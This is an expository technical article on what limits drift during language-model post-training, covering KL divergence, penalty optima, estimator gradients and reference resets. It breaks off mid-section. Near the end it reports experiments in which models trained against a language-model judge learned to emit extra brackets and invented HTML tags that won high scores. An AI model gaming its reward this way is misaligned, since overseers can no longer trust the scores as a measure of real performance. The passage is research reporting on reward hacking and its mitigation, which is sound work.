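# What limits how far alignment training moves a language model from its pretrained state

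## Alignment training and how to measure how far it moves a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the preceding text. Developers build such a model in two phases. Pretraining fits the network to trillions of tokens of text, producing a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Alignment training, which developers more often call post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some requests and answers in a recognisable manner.

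Post-training is much shorter than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine, including repeated runs of each stage to find good settings. Post-training also tends to leave the model close to its pretrained state. This helps preserve the abilities acquired in pretraining, but it also means that training may not have completely removed an unwanted behaviour.

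### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of what post-training changes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, and stops. The base model already contained the fact, and post-training changed what the model does with it.

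Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the response tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, and Tülu 3 used about a million examples.

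Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of responses that score well. For a prompt x and a response y, the InstructGPT team maximized the average of

reward(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

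Here π is the policy, which is the model in training treated as a probability distribution over responses, and π_SFT is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that pursues the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. Each training example pairs a preferred response y_w with a rejected one y_l, and the loss is

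−ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and π_ref is the reference model, the frozen model against which the method measures change. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference model, over the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the standard stages and normally the last. It replaces the reward model with a program that runs checks, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Other recipes repeat stages or add new ones. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning twice, and several 2026 models add a stage that merges separately trained specialists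 into one model.

### Where each stage starts

Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. In the usual order, only SFT starts from the base model, so a KL penalty in a later stage measures distance from a model that is already an assistant. InstructGPT's penalty, for example, measured distance from the SFT model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the OLMo 2 recipe with two RLVR stages, each with a KL penalty against a frozen copy of its own starting model, so the second stage's penalty doesn't include how far the model moved in the first.

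Training stages with the same name can start from different checkpoints. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), who followed the Olmo 3 family stage by stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, point out that the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think. *WildTrace* (2026) instead ran SFT on the Instruct dataset from the base model. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

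Many papers use "base model" for whatever model their own training run started from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the distance of a trained language model from "the base model", but that starting model is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. Every run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, also starts from an instruct model. So most published figures for drift, the change in a model's output distribution relative to its starting model, measure only the last part of the move away from the pretrained model.

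### KL divergence

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a prompt to which a model can respond in just two ways, with a refusal or with an answer. Suppose the starting model refuses half the time and the trained model refuses nine times in ten. Then KL(trained, starting) is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swap the two models and the result is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51. The first of these is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's outputs. The second is the forward KL, which averages over the starting model's outputs. They drift much further apart when one of the probabilities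 is tiny:

| Refusal rate before training | Refusal rate after training | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL is large when the trained model often produces something that the starting model almost never produced. It is small when training only suppresses a behaviour. If the starting model gives two responses equally often, completely suppressing one raises reverse KL only to ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Forward KL does the opposite, growing without bound as the trained model stops giving a response that used to be common. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, so a model can drop half of what it used to do with a modest penalty, but the penalty is large if it often does something that was rare at the start.

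People often call KL a distance, as Lambert does while noting that it lacks the formal properties of one. The order of the arguments matters, as the table shows, and the KLs of successive training stages need not sum to the KL between the first and last models. For example, if one stage raises the refusal rate from 50% to 70% and the next raises it from 70% to 90%, the reverse KLs of the two stages are 0.08 and 0.12 nats, which sum to 0.20, but the reverse KL from start to finish is 0.37. A recipe with several stages, each of which stays close to its own reference model, can therefore end further from the base model than the per-stage figures suggest.

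Real responses have hundreds of tokens, so there are far too many possible responses to sum over. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe the usual solution: sample responses from the trained model and average the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to them. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at its successive tokens, each given the text before it (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025).

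Whether reverse KL is summed over a response or averaged per token can change which model ranks as having drifted further. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 variants of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured reverse KL both ways on held-out prompts. A variant trained on a logic task had the highest drift per token in the study, at 4.10 nats, but its responses were five tokens long and its total per response was 20.6 nats. A variant trained on mathematics drifted only 0.09 nats per token, but its total was 40.4 nats over responses of 553 tokens. Across all 27 variants, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.15, effectively none. The right measure depends on the purpose. An InstructGPT-style penalty applies to the sum, while the mean is needed to judge how odd the text looks at a typical point.

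### On which prompts?

A KL figure is also an average over prompts, and training rarely moves a model equally on all of them. If training shifts the response distribution by 5 nats on one prompt in ten thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is 0.0005 nats. That would look like no change unless the test set happened to contain an affected prompt.

The choice of text on which to measure KL depends on what the researchers want to know. *RL's Razor* measures KL on prompts from the new task. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) trains models to output document identifiers and measures forward KL on ordinary prose to check for damage to ordinary language.

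*TMS* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method of that name, proves that if a task scores responses between 0 and 1, the average score can change by no more than the average of √(2 · KL) over the same prompts, where KL is the reverse KL of whole responses. A small KL on mathematics problems therefore does not guarantee a small change on safety questions. Once the KL passes half a nat, the bound exceeds 1, the largest change possible, so it places no limit on the models that Davion and Rui measured at 20 and 40 nats.

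The evidence is mixed on whether KL on one set of prompts predicts behaviour on another. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting, the loss of ability on earlier tasks. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the same relationship in two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. KL correlated moderately with forgetting on one training set, but on another, made up of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so these results hardly refute the earlier finding, but they are reason enough not to treat KL on the training task as a general measure of damage.

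### Distance in the weights

The other way to measure movement is to compare parameters instead of outputs. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices, and the weight change ΔW for each matrix is the trained matrix minus the starting one. Three summaries of ΔW are common in the literature.

- **Relative Frobenius norm.** Square every entry of ΔW, add them up and take the square root, then divide by the same quantity for the starting matrix. A value of 0.01 means that the change is 1% of the size of the original.
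- **Largest singular value**, also called the spectral norm. This is the greatest factor by which ΔW can stretch any input vector. Two changes with the same Frobenius norm can differ widely here. If ΔW has Frobenius norm 1 and acts along a single direction, its largest singular value is 1. If the same amount is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, it is 1/64.
- **Share of weights changed.** This is the fraction of entries that differ at all after training. It depends on the number format, because a coarse format rounds small updates away.

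None of these determines how far the outputs move. A layer multiplies its weights by a vector of activations, so the effect of a weight change depends on the direction of the activations. If the activations on real text never have a component along some direction, ΔW can be enormous in that direction without changing any output on that text. Reordering a layer's hidden units, and the next layer's weights to match, also changes nearly every weight in both matrices while the network still computes exactly the same function.

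Conversely, a small change to the weights can change behavior a lot. Suppose that on certain requests the activations have a component of length 100 along one direction, and that training adds a change of size 0.05 connecting this direction to the score of the token that opens a refusal. The score rises by 5, which multiplies the odds of the token by about 148, so a refusal that began 1% of responses now begins 60% of them. In a matrix with a Frobenius norm of 50, this is a relative change of 0.1%. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary linear algebra.

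Shenfeld and colleagues measured how loosely weight changes are linked to changes in outputs. They pretrained a small network on two image tasks, fine-tuned it on one of them in many different ways, and tested which quantity best predicted forgetting on the other. Forward KL explained 96% of the variance and reverse KL 93%, while the largest singular value of the weight change explained 58% and the sum of absolute weight changes 34%. Forgetting was sometimes absent after large weight changes and substantial after small ones. The network had only three layers, so I would not expect the exact percentages to hold for very different models. Given the algebra, I would be surprised if the ordering were an accident, but forgetting is itself a change in outputs, so measures of outputs had an advantage in predicting it.

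### Why equal KL does not mean equal training

Output distance also doesn't reliably show how much a model has improved, because different methods can reach the same improvement at different distances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared two ways of pushing a model towards a high reward. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, mostly without a KL penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL for best-of-n is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a KL of only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL for the same improvement.

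They concluded that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A change unrelated to the reward adds KL without improving the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. The warning applies to any comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning. If one ends at 2 nats and the other at 10, the second has moved its outputs further by this measure, but that does not necessarily mean it has learned five times as much or that its new behaviour is more firmly in place.

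### Three meanings of "limit"

Claims about what limits drift often run together three different things.

A limit can be a penalty in the training objective, which discourages drift without ruling out any distance. The KL penalty, for example, subtracts β units of reward for every nat of drift. With β at 0.1, a change that adds 5 nats loses 0.5 units of reward, so training still favours the change if it raises reward by more than that before the penalty.

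A limit can also be a bound on how far training can move the model. If no single update moves the weights by more than some length s, then n updates cannot move them by more than n · s, whatever the reward. The learning rate and the number of steps limit movement in this way. PPO also limits movement, though less directly. As Gao and colleagues point out, it discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL from the initial one. But that recent version changes as training proceeds, so the model can still move far from its initial state given enough steps.

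The remaining sense is a preference for near solutions among equally good ones. Suppose a starting model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, an equally correct answer B with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. The nearest policy in reverse KL that is always right keeps the two-to-one ratio of A to B and is 0.11 nats from the starting model. A policy that always gives B is just as accurate but is 1.20 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples converges to the nearest perfect policy. SFT on demonstrations that all contain B moves the model toward the distant one. This preference neither penalizes distance nor caps it, so it doesn't keep the model close to its starting point if every good solution is far away.

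The difference matters because developers can remove the KL penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used one as of 2026, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards many teams have dropped it. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3, called this common practice, and reported neither over-optimization nor unstable training as a result.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity by sampling 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and comparing their meanings. SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line, while the penalty-free reinforcement learning stage changed it by 4 and 5 percentage points. Diversity is only a rough stand-in for drift, and the average hides at least one large change. On grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line.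 Still, by this measure, the models mostly stayed near their starting point during reinforcement learning, even without a penalty for leaving it, but did not during SFT. These measurements don't show what keeps a model close when the objective no longer penalizes distance, or whether it would stay close if training ran longer or pushed harder.

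## The explicit KL penalty

The KL penalty is the usual explanation for why a model stays close to its starting point. Training should stop moving the model once further drift would add more to the penalty than to the reward. For any reward and any β, a short formula gives the distribution at which that happens. The formula also shows how much a penalty of a given size can hold a model back, which is often very little with the right-or-wrong rewards now common in reasoning training.

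### The optimum of the penalized objective

Fix a prompt. Write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of response y, and r(y) for the reward. Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

average of r(y) over π − β · KL(π, π_ref)

To find it, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and renormalize:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

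Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z. Put this in place of the reward in the objective and the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and points out that even if a network cannot represent π\* exactly, maximizing the objective still means minimizing the reverse KL to π\*.

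According to the formula, if response a scores one point higher than response b, training should multiply the ratio of a's probability to b's by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If rewards run from 0 to 1, training can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β) over the reference model. With β at 0.1, this is enough to make a one-in-a-hundred response the usual one, but a one-in-a-billion response stays very rare.

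The penalty also limits total drift. The optimum scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective, so its KL from the reference cannot exceed the reward gained divided by β. If that gain is at most 1, the limit is 10 nats when β is 0.1 and 1,000 nats when β is 0.001.

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, where a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, and a smaller β gives the likelihood more weight. Gao and colleagues use this reading, which they take from Korbak, Perez and Buckley, to suggest that extra size may only give a more accurate prior over human demonstrations, which would explain why their larger policy did not over-optimize more than the smaller one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list reinforcement learning with a KL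 penalty, alongside prompting, as a way to condition a pretrained model, meaning to sample from the part of its distribution that fits some observation. They are unsure whether this describes models after RLHF well. The prior is also usually the SFT model, so even a perfect Bayesian update would start from that model rather than the base model.

### A task with 10% starting success

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right 10% of the time. At the optimum the success rate is

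0.1 · exp(1/β) / ( 0.1 · exp(1/β) + 0.9 )

| β | Success rate at the optimum | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 2.30 |

The last two rows are nearly identical because the optimum is already close to its limit at β = 0.1. Cutting β to 0.01 adds 0.04 percentage points of success and less than a hundredth of a nat. Dymetman proves that as β goes to zero, the optimum converges to the reference model conditioned on success, and that no other distribution with perfect success is closer to the reference model in reverse KL. Conditioning on success discards the wrong answers and multiplies the probability of every right one by ten. Each remaining response then has a log-ratio of ln 10, so the KL is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

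The value at which β starts to matter depends on how rarely the reference model succeeds. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, conditioning on success gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference model, and with β at 0.1 the optimal policy succeeds only about 2% of the time. The same β can therefore have a negligible effect on one prompt and a decisive one on another in the same training run. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90%, for instance, requires a β of about 0.23.

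A reward model, by contrast, gives graded scores and seldom scores two responses exactly equal. If one response has the highest score, lowering β keeps moving the optimum toward it. A response of several hundred tokens might have a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, so a policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of 200 nats from the reference. Changing β therefore affects how far the model moves over a wide range of β values, and the penalty may be limiting movement toward a response that the reward model has overrated.

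All of this describes the ideal optimum, which a real network may be unable to represent. Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible responses, three of them correct. One imperfect policy is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. By the formula, the penalized objective ranks the second policy higher once β falls below about 0.06. So although a small β hardly changes the ideal optimum, it can make a few points of accuracy outweigh a large loss of variety among policies that fall short of that optimum. Dymetman offers this as an explanation for why models often lose diversity in RLVR even with a penalty.

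### Penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested how a KL penalty affects the true quality of a model's responses. Collecting enough human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels and then trained policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its SFT starting point, its gold score rose and then fell while its proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d · (a − b · ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants.

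In their experiment on penalties, Gao and colleagues varied only the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs that reached the same KL had the same gold score whatever the coefficient, even with no penalty. A larger penalty made the gold score level off sooner. They therefore likened the penalty to early stopping, a comparison with a formal basis in optimization theory.

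At a given KL, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the proxy but not measurably higher on the gold model. One would expect this from an objective that rewards a high proxy score and penalizes KL. The penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so the team set it to zero in all their other experiments.

Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, most of which they had left at PPO's defaults. PPO itself slows drift, so the runs without a KL penalty were also restrained. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

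In the experiment, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, and it was still growing when the runs ended. It levelled off under the larger penalties, so a penalty with enough weight does stop a model from drifting further.

The equivalence with early stopping hasn't held everywhere. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences. They stopped every run early according to its win rate in training, and searched for the best penalty strength at each model size. The penalty still raised win rates against reference responses, from 12.8% to 16.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and from 44.2% to 52.8% at three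 billion. If a penalty did no more than stop training early, it should have added little to runs that already stopped early. One possible reason is that Ackermann and colleagues made a single update per batch of responses, so PPO's built-in restraint had no effect. The explicit penalty may therefore have supplied a restraint that the 2022 runs already had.

### When the KL term exerts no pull

A penalty can also appear in the code, with a sensible coefficient, and fail to hold the model back. Training programs estimate KL from sampled responses, and two estimators are common:

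k1 = ln( π / π_ref )

k3 = π_ref / π − 1 − ln( π_ref / π )

Both estimates average to the reverse KL over the trained model's own responses. k3 is attractive because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it.

Training depends on the gradient of the KL, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong gradient. The clearest case is k1 in the loss. The reference model is frozen, so its term vanishes on differentiation, leaving only ∇ln π. Averaged over the model's own samples, this gradient is Σ π · ∇ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0, because the probabilities always sum to 1. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its main example of an estimator that measures KL well but can be useless for controlling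 it.

In the earlier example, a model refuses a request half the time before training and nine times in ten afterwards. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of refusal, controls its behaviour. The middle column below shows how strongly the penalty pulls that parameter back toward its starting value under each of the four combinations. The right-hand column summarizes training runs by Shah and colleagues on mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

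| Estimator and placement | Pull toward the starting model | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |

Only the first row is the true gradient of the reverse KL. The last row has the wrong sign, so it pushes the model further from where it started. Shah and colleagues found that when k1 in the loss did not destabilize training, it performed much like no penalty, as the algebra predicts. They suspect that the instability came from noise, because the gradient of k1 averages zero but still varies from batch to batch.

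The third row is the version that GRPO made popular. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. Shah and colleagues show that its KL term follows the gradient of the forward KL at each token, so it penalizes a different quantity from the one in the objective. Liu and colleagues compare the multipliers on a sampled response, which are ln(π/π_ref) for the reverse KL and 1 − π_ref/π for k3 in the loss. If training has made a response a thousand times more likely, the multipliers are 6.9 and 0.999, and the second can never exceed 1. If the response has become a thousand times less likely, they are −6.9 and −999. GRPO's penalty is therefore weak against new behaviour, which the reverse KL is supposed to discourage, and can be very strong when a response has nearly disappeared.

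Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss also changes how drift adds up over a long response. In the reward, the log-ratios of all the tokens sum to one number that applies to the whole response, while in the loss each token has only its own small term. With the same β, a small drift on each of 500 tokens can therefore produce a substantial pull when the penalty is in the reward and a faint one when it is in the loss.

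Shah and colleagues got better results from the correct gradient. With β at 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for the Qwen model, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. With both stable versions, though, accuracy was higher when β was lower. Liu and colleagues prove that half the squared log-ratio, placed in the loss, has the same gradient as k1 in the reward if the responses come from the current policy.

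### Moving the reference model

A KL penalty measured from a frozen reference model stops limiting total drift if developers keep replacing that model. In a reference reset, they replace the reference with a copy of the current policy partway through training, which returns the measured KL to zero.

On the task with 10% starting success, the first optimum with a β of 0.5 succeeds 45% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference model and training is repeated with the same β, the next optimum succeeds 86% of the time. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.41 nats in the first round and 0.36 in the second, but the final policy is 1.58 nats from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues derive the general rule that i rounds with coefficient β have the same ideal optimum as one round with coefficient β/i.

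Resetting the reference model during training can outperform a single run with a weaker penalty, even though both have the same ideal optimum. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with constant penalties on summaries of Reddit posts, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For Pythia 1B, a small open model, resets at fixed intervals outperformed every constant β they tried. The win rate against human-written summaries was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO with a tuned constant penalty. Resets also helped Pythia 2.8B (76.4% against 68.5%) and Qwen 2.5 0.5B (70.2% against 54.1%), but made no real difference to Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.0% against 82.5%).

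They attribute the difference to the path that training takes. After each reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradients grow. Once the reward levels off, the gradients shrink, and over the same period the reward model becomes more accurate on the responses the policy now produces. The next round therefore starts where the reward is more reliable. Whatever the exact mechanism, two procedures with the same theoretical optimum produced quite different models, so the closed-form solution is a poor guide to where a finite run will stop.

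### Beta in DPO

DPO also has a β, which people often describe as the strength of a KL penalty. That description comes from DPO's derivation. Solving the closed-form optimum for the reward gives β · ln(π\*/π_ref) + β · ln Z. The Z terms cancel when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can fit the preferences using log-ratios alone. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes β in this setting as an inverse temperature, which converts a gap between log-ratios into a degree of confidence that one response is better.

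A larger β makes the loss flatten out sooner as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios widens, which slows the model's movement but doesn't limit KL. For the loss to reflect 99% confidence in the preferred response, the gap has to reach 46 nats when β is 0.1 and 460 nats when β is 0.01. Even then, the loss is above zero and keeps falling as the gap widens. If each pair appears with a single, consistent label, no finite gap minimizes the loss.

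The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Both responses can lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more, and the freed probability can go to responses outside the dataset. The reverse KL is an average over the trained model's own outputs, and standard DPO never samples from the model during training. So β determines the model DPO would reach with unlimited data and a perfect fit, but it does not cap the KL in a real run.

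Lee and colleagues argue against using a single β for every pair. Their method estimates how well the model would separate the two responses under a slightly higher and a slightly lower β, then shifts β for that pair in whichever direction separates them better. It outperformed most DPO variants on general chat benchmarks. Resets affected DPO less than GRPO in the summarization experiment. They changed DPO's results by less than two percentage points, up or down, on all four models.

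### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a fully open recipe for training reasoning models without a KL term. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, it reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek's comparable run had reached 47% with twice as many steps. *DAPO* treats the penalty as unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its initial distribution. This is an argument for permitting drift, but it doesn't show whether drift stays small without a penalty. The published ablation raises the score from 30% to 50% by adding five other techniques one at a time, and no step isolates the effect of the KL term. *DAPO* also keeps PPO-style clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability more than 28% above its value under the policy that sampled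 it.

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the KL penalty in *Self-Aligned Reward*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 500 steps and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 41.5% before training to 53.4% with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001, and to 54.0% with no penalty. In a version that also rewards short answers, removing the penalty raised accuracy from 52.6% to 52.8%. In their own method, which adds a reward for answers that depend closely on the question, removing it lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%.

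They read the small differences as evidence that training does not diverge much from the base model without the penalty. But the ablation compares accuracy and response length, and two models can match on both while differing widely in KL. The penalty was also so weak that removing it was unlikely to change much. At β = 0.001, moving the full 2.30 nats in the 10% example reduces the reward by 0.0023, and even the 40 nats that Davion and Rui measured in their mathematics variant would reduce it by only 0.04. The result supports dropping a coefficient of 0.001, but it doesn't show what a strong penalty would have done.

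Most RLHF recipes keep the penalty, but recipes with checkable rewards are split. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5, along with Olmo 3, as trained without it, and cite the Kimi team as having kept it for stability. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) cite several large runs from 2025 that used no penalty and other large recipes that used one, including DeepSeek-R1 and a recipe from 2026. In their own mathematics experiments, a lower β gave higher and more stable accuracy, although some of those runs used a sharpened version of the reference model in place of the original.

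The 10% example suggests a reason for this split. When a program checks the answer, changing β barely moves the ideal optimum as long as β stays small, and the penalty only helps choose among equally correct policies. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples already tends to favor policies close to the starting model. When a learned model scores the answer, the policy may raise its score just by exploiting an error in the scoring.

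### Flawed rewards and stale data

Ackermann and colleagues compared the two situations on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one set of runs, a program checked the answers. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. Before training, the smaller model solved 3.0% of the test problems and the larger one 37.5%. The table gives their true accuracy after training.

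| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty did not help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points. With a judge, the larger model's score fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty. In the judged runs without regularization, models had learned to produce extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that the judge scored highly. The penalty prevented most of this damage, presumably because such text was very improbable under the reference model, which made the penalty large.

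The other good argument for a penalty is that it can stabilize training when the data is out of date. Large training systems often generate responses and update weights at the same time, so the policy has already changed by the time a response reaches the optimizer. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with β at 0.005 and three levels of delay. Applying the penalty either as k1 in the reward or as k3 in the loss kept training stable where runs without a penalty became unstable. So a coefficient too small to have much effect on the ideal optimum can still stabilize training. Shah and colleagues also note that, according to earlier work, regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

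Gradient regularization, the last column of the table, addresses flawed rewards without penalizing distance. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training toward flat regions, where a small change to the weights hardly changes the reward. The reasoning is that a reward model's errors often form narrow peaks, where two responses that mean nearly the same thing get very different scores because one exploits a quirk. A policy in a flat region is less likely to be on such a peak. To compute the extra term, the program takes a small trial step along the gradient, measures the gradient again and uses the difference. In one setup, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

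Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row of the table and also on AlpacaFarm, where the three-billion-parameter model's win rate was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty. For these tasks at least, staying near the reference model helped keep the reward reliable, but gradient regularization worked better. The evidence comes from models of three billion parameters or fewer, and the supporting theory assumes continuous actions, while language models choose among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could make things worse if a reward model is wrong across a broad, flat region, because gradient regularization may lead the policy into that region.

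## Number of steps and learning rate

Even without a KL penalty, the number of updates and the learning rate, which scales each update, together limit how far the weights can move. In reinforcement learning this limit is often small, but it is harder to tell whether it explains why the outputs change so little.

### The travel bound

Write θ₀ for the starting weights and Δ₁ to Δₙ for the n updates. The total change is the sum of the updates, so it cannot be longer than their lengths laid end to end:

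‖θₙ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖Δ₁‖ + ‖Δ₂‖ + … + ‖Δₙ‖

This holds for any data, reward or network, but turning it into a number requires the size of a step. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, a step is the learning rate η times the gradient, so a large gradient produces a large step. Adam, which almost all language-model training uses in some form, mostly removes that dependence. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by

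Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were ten times larger, m and √v would both be ten times larger and the step would stay the same. A weight whose gradient never changes moves by one learning rate per step.

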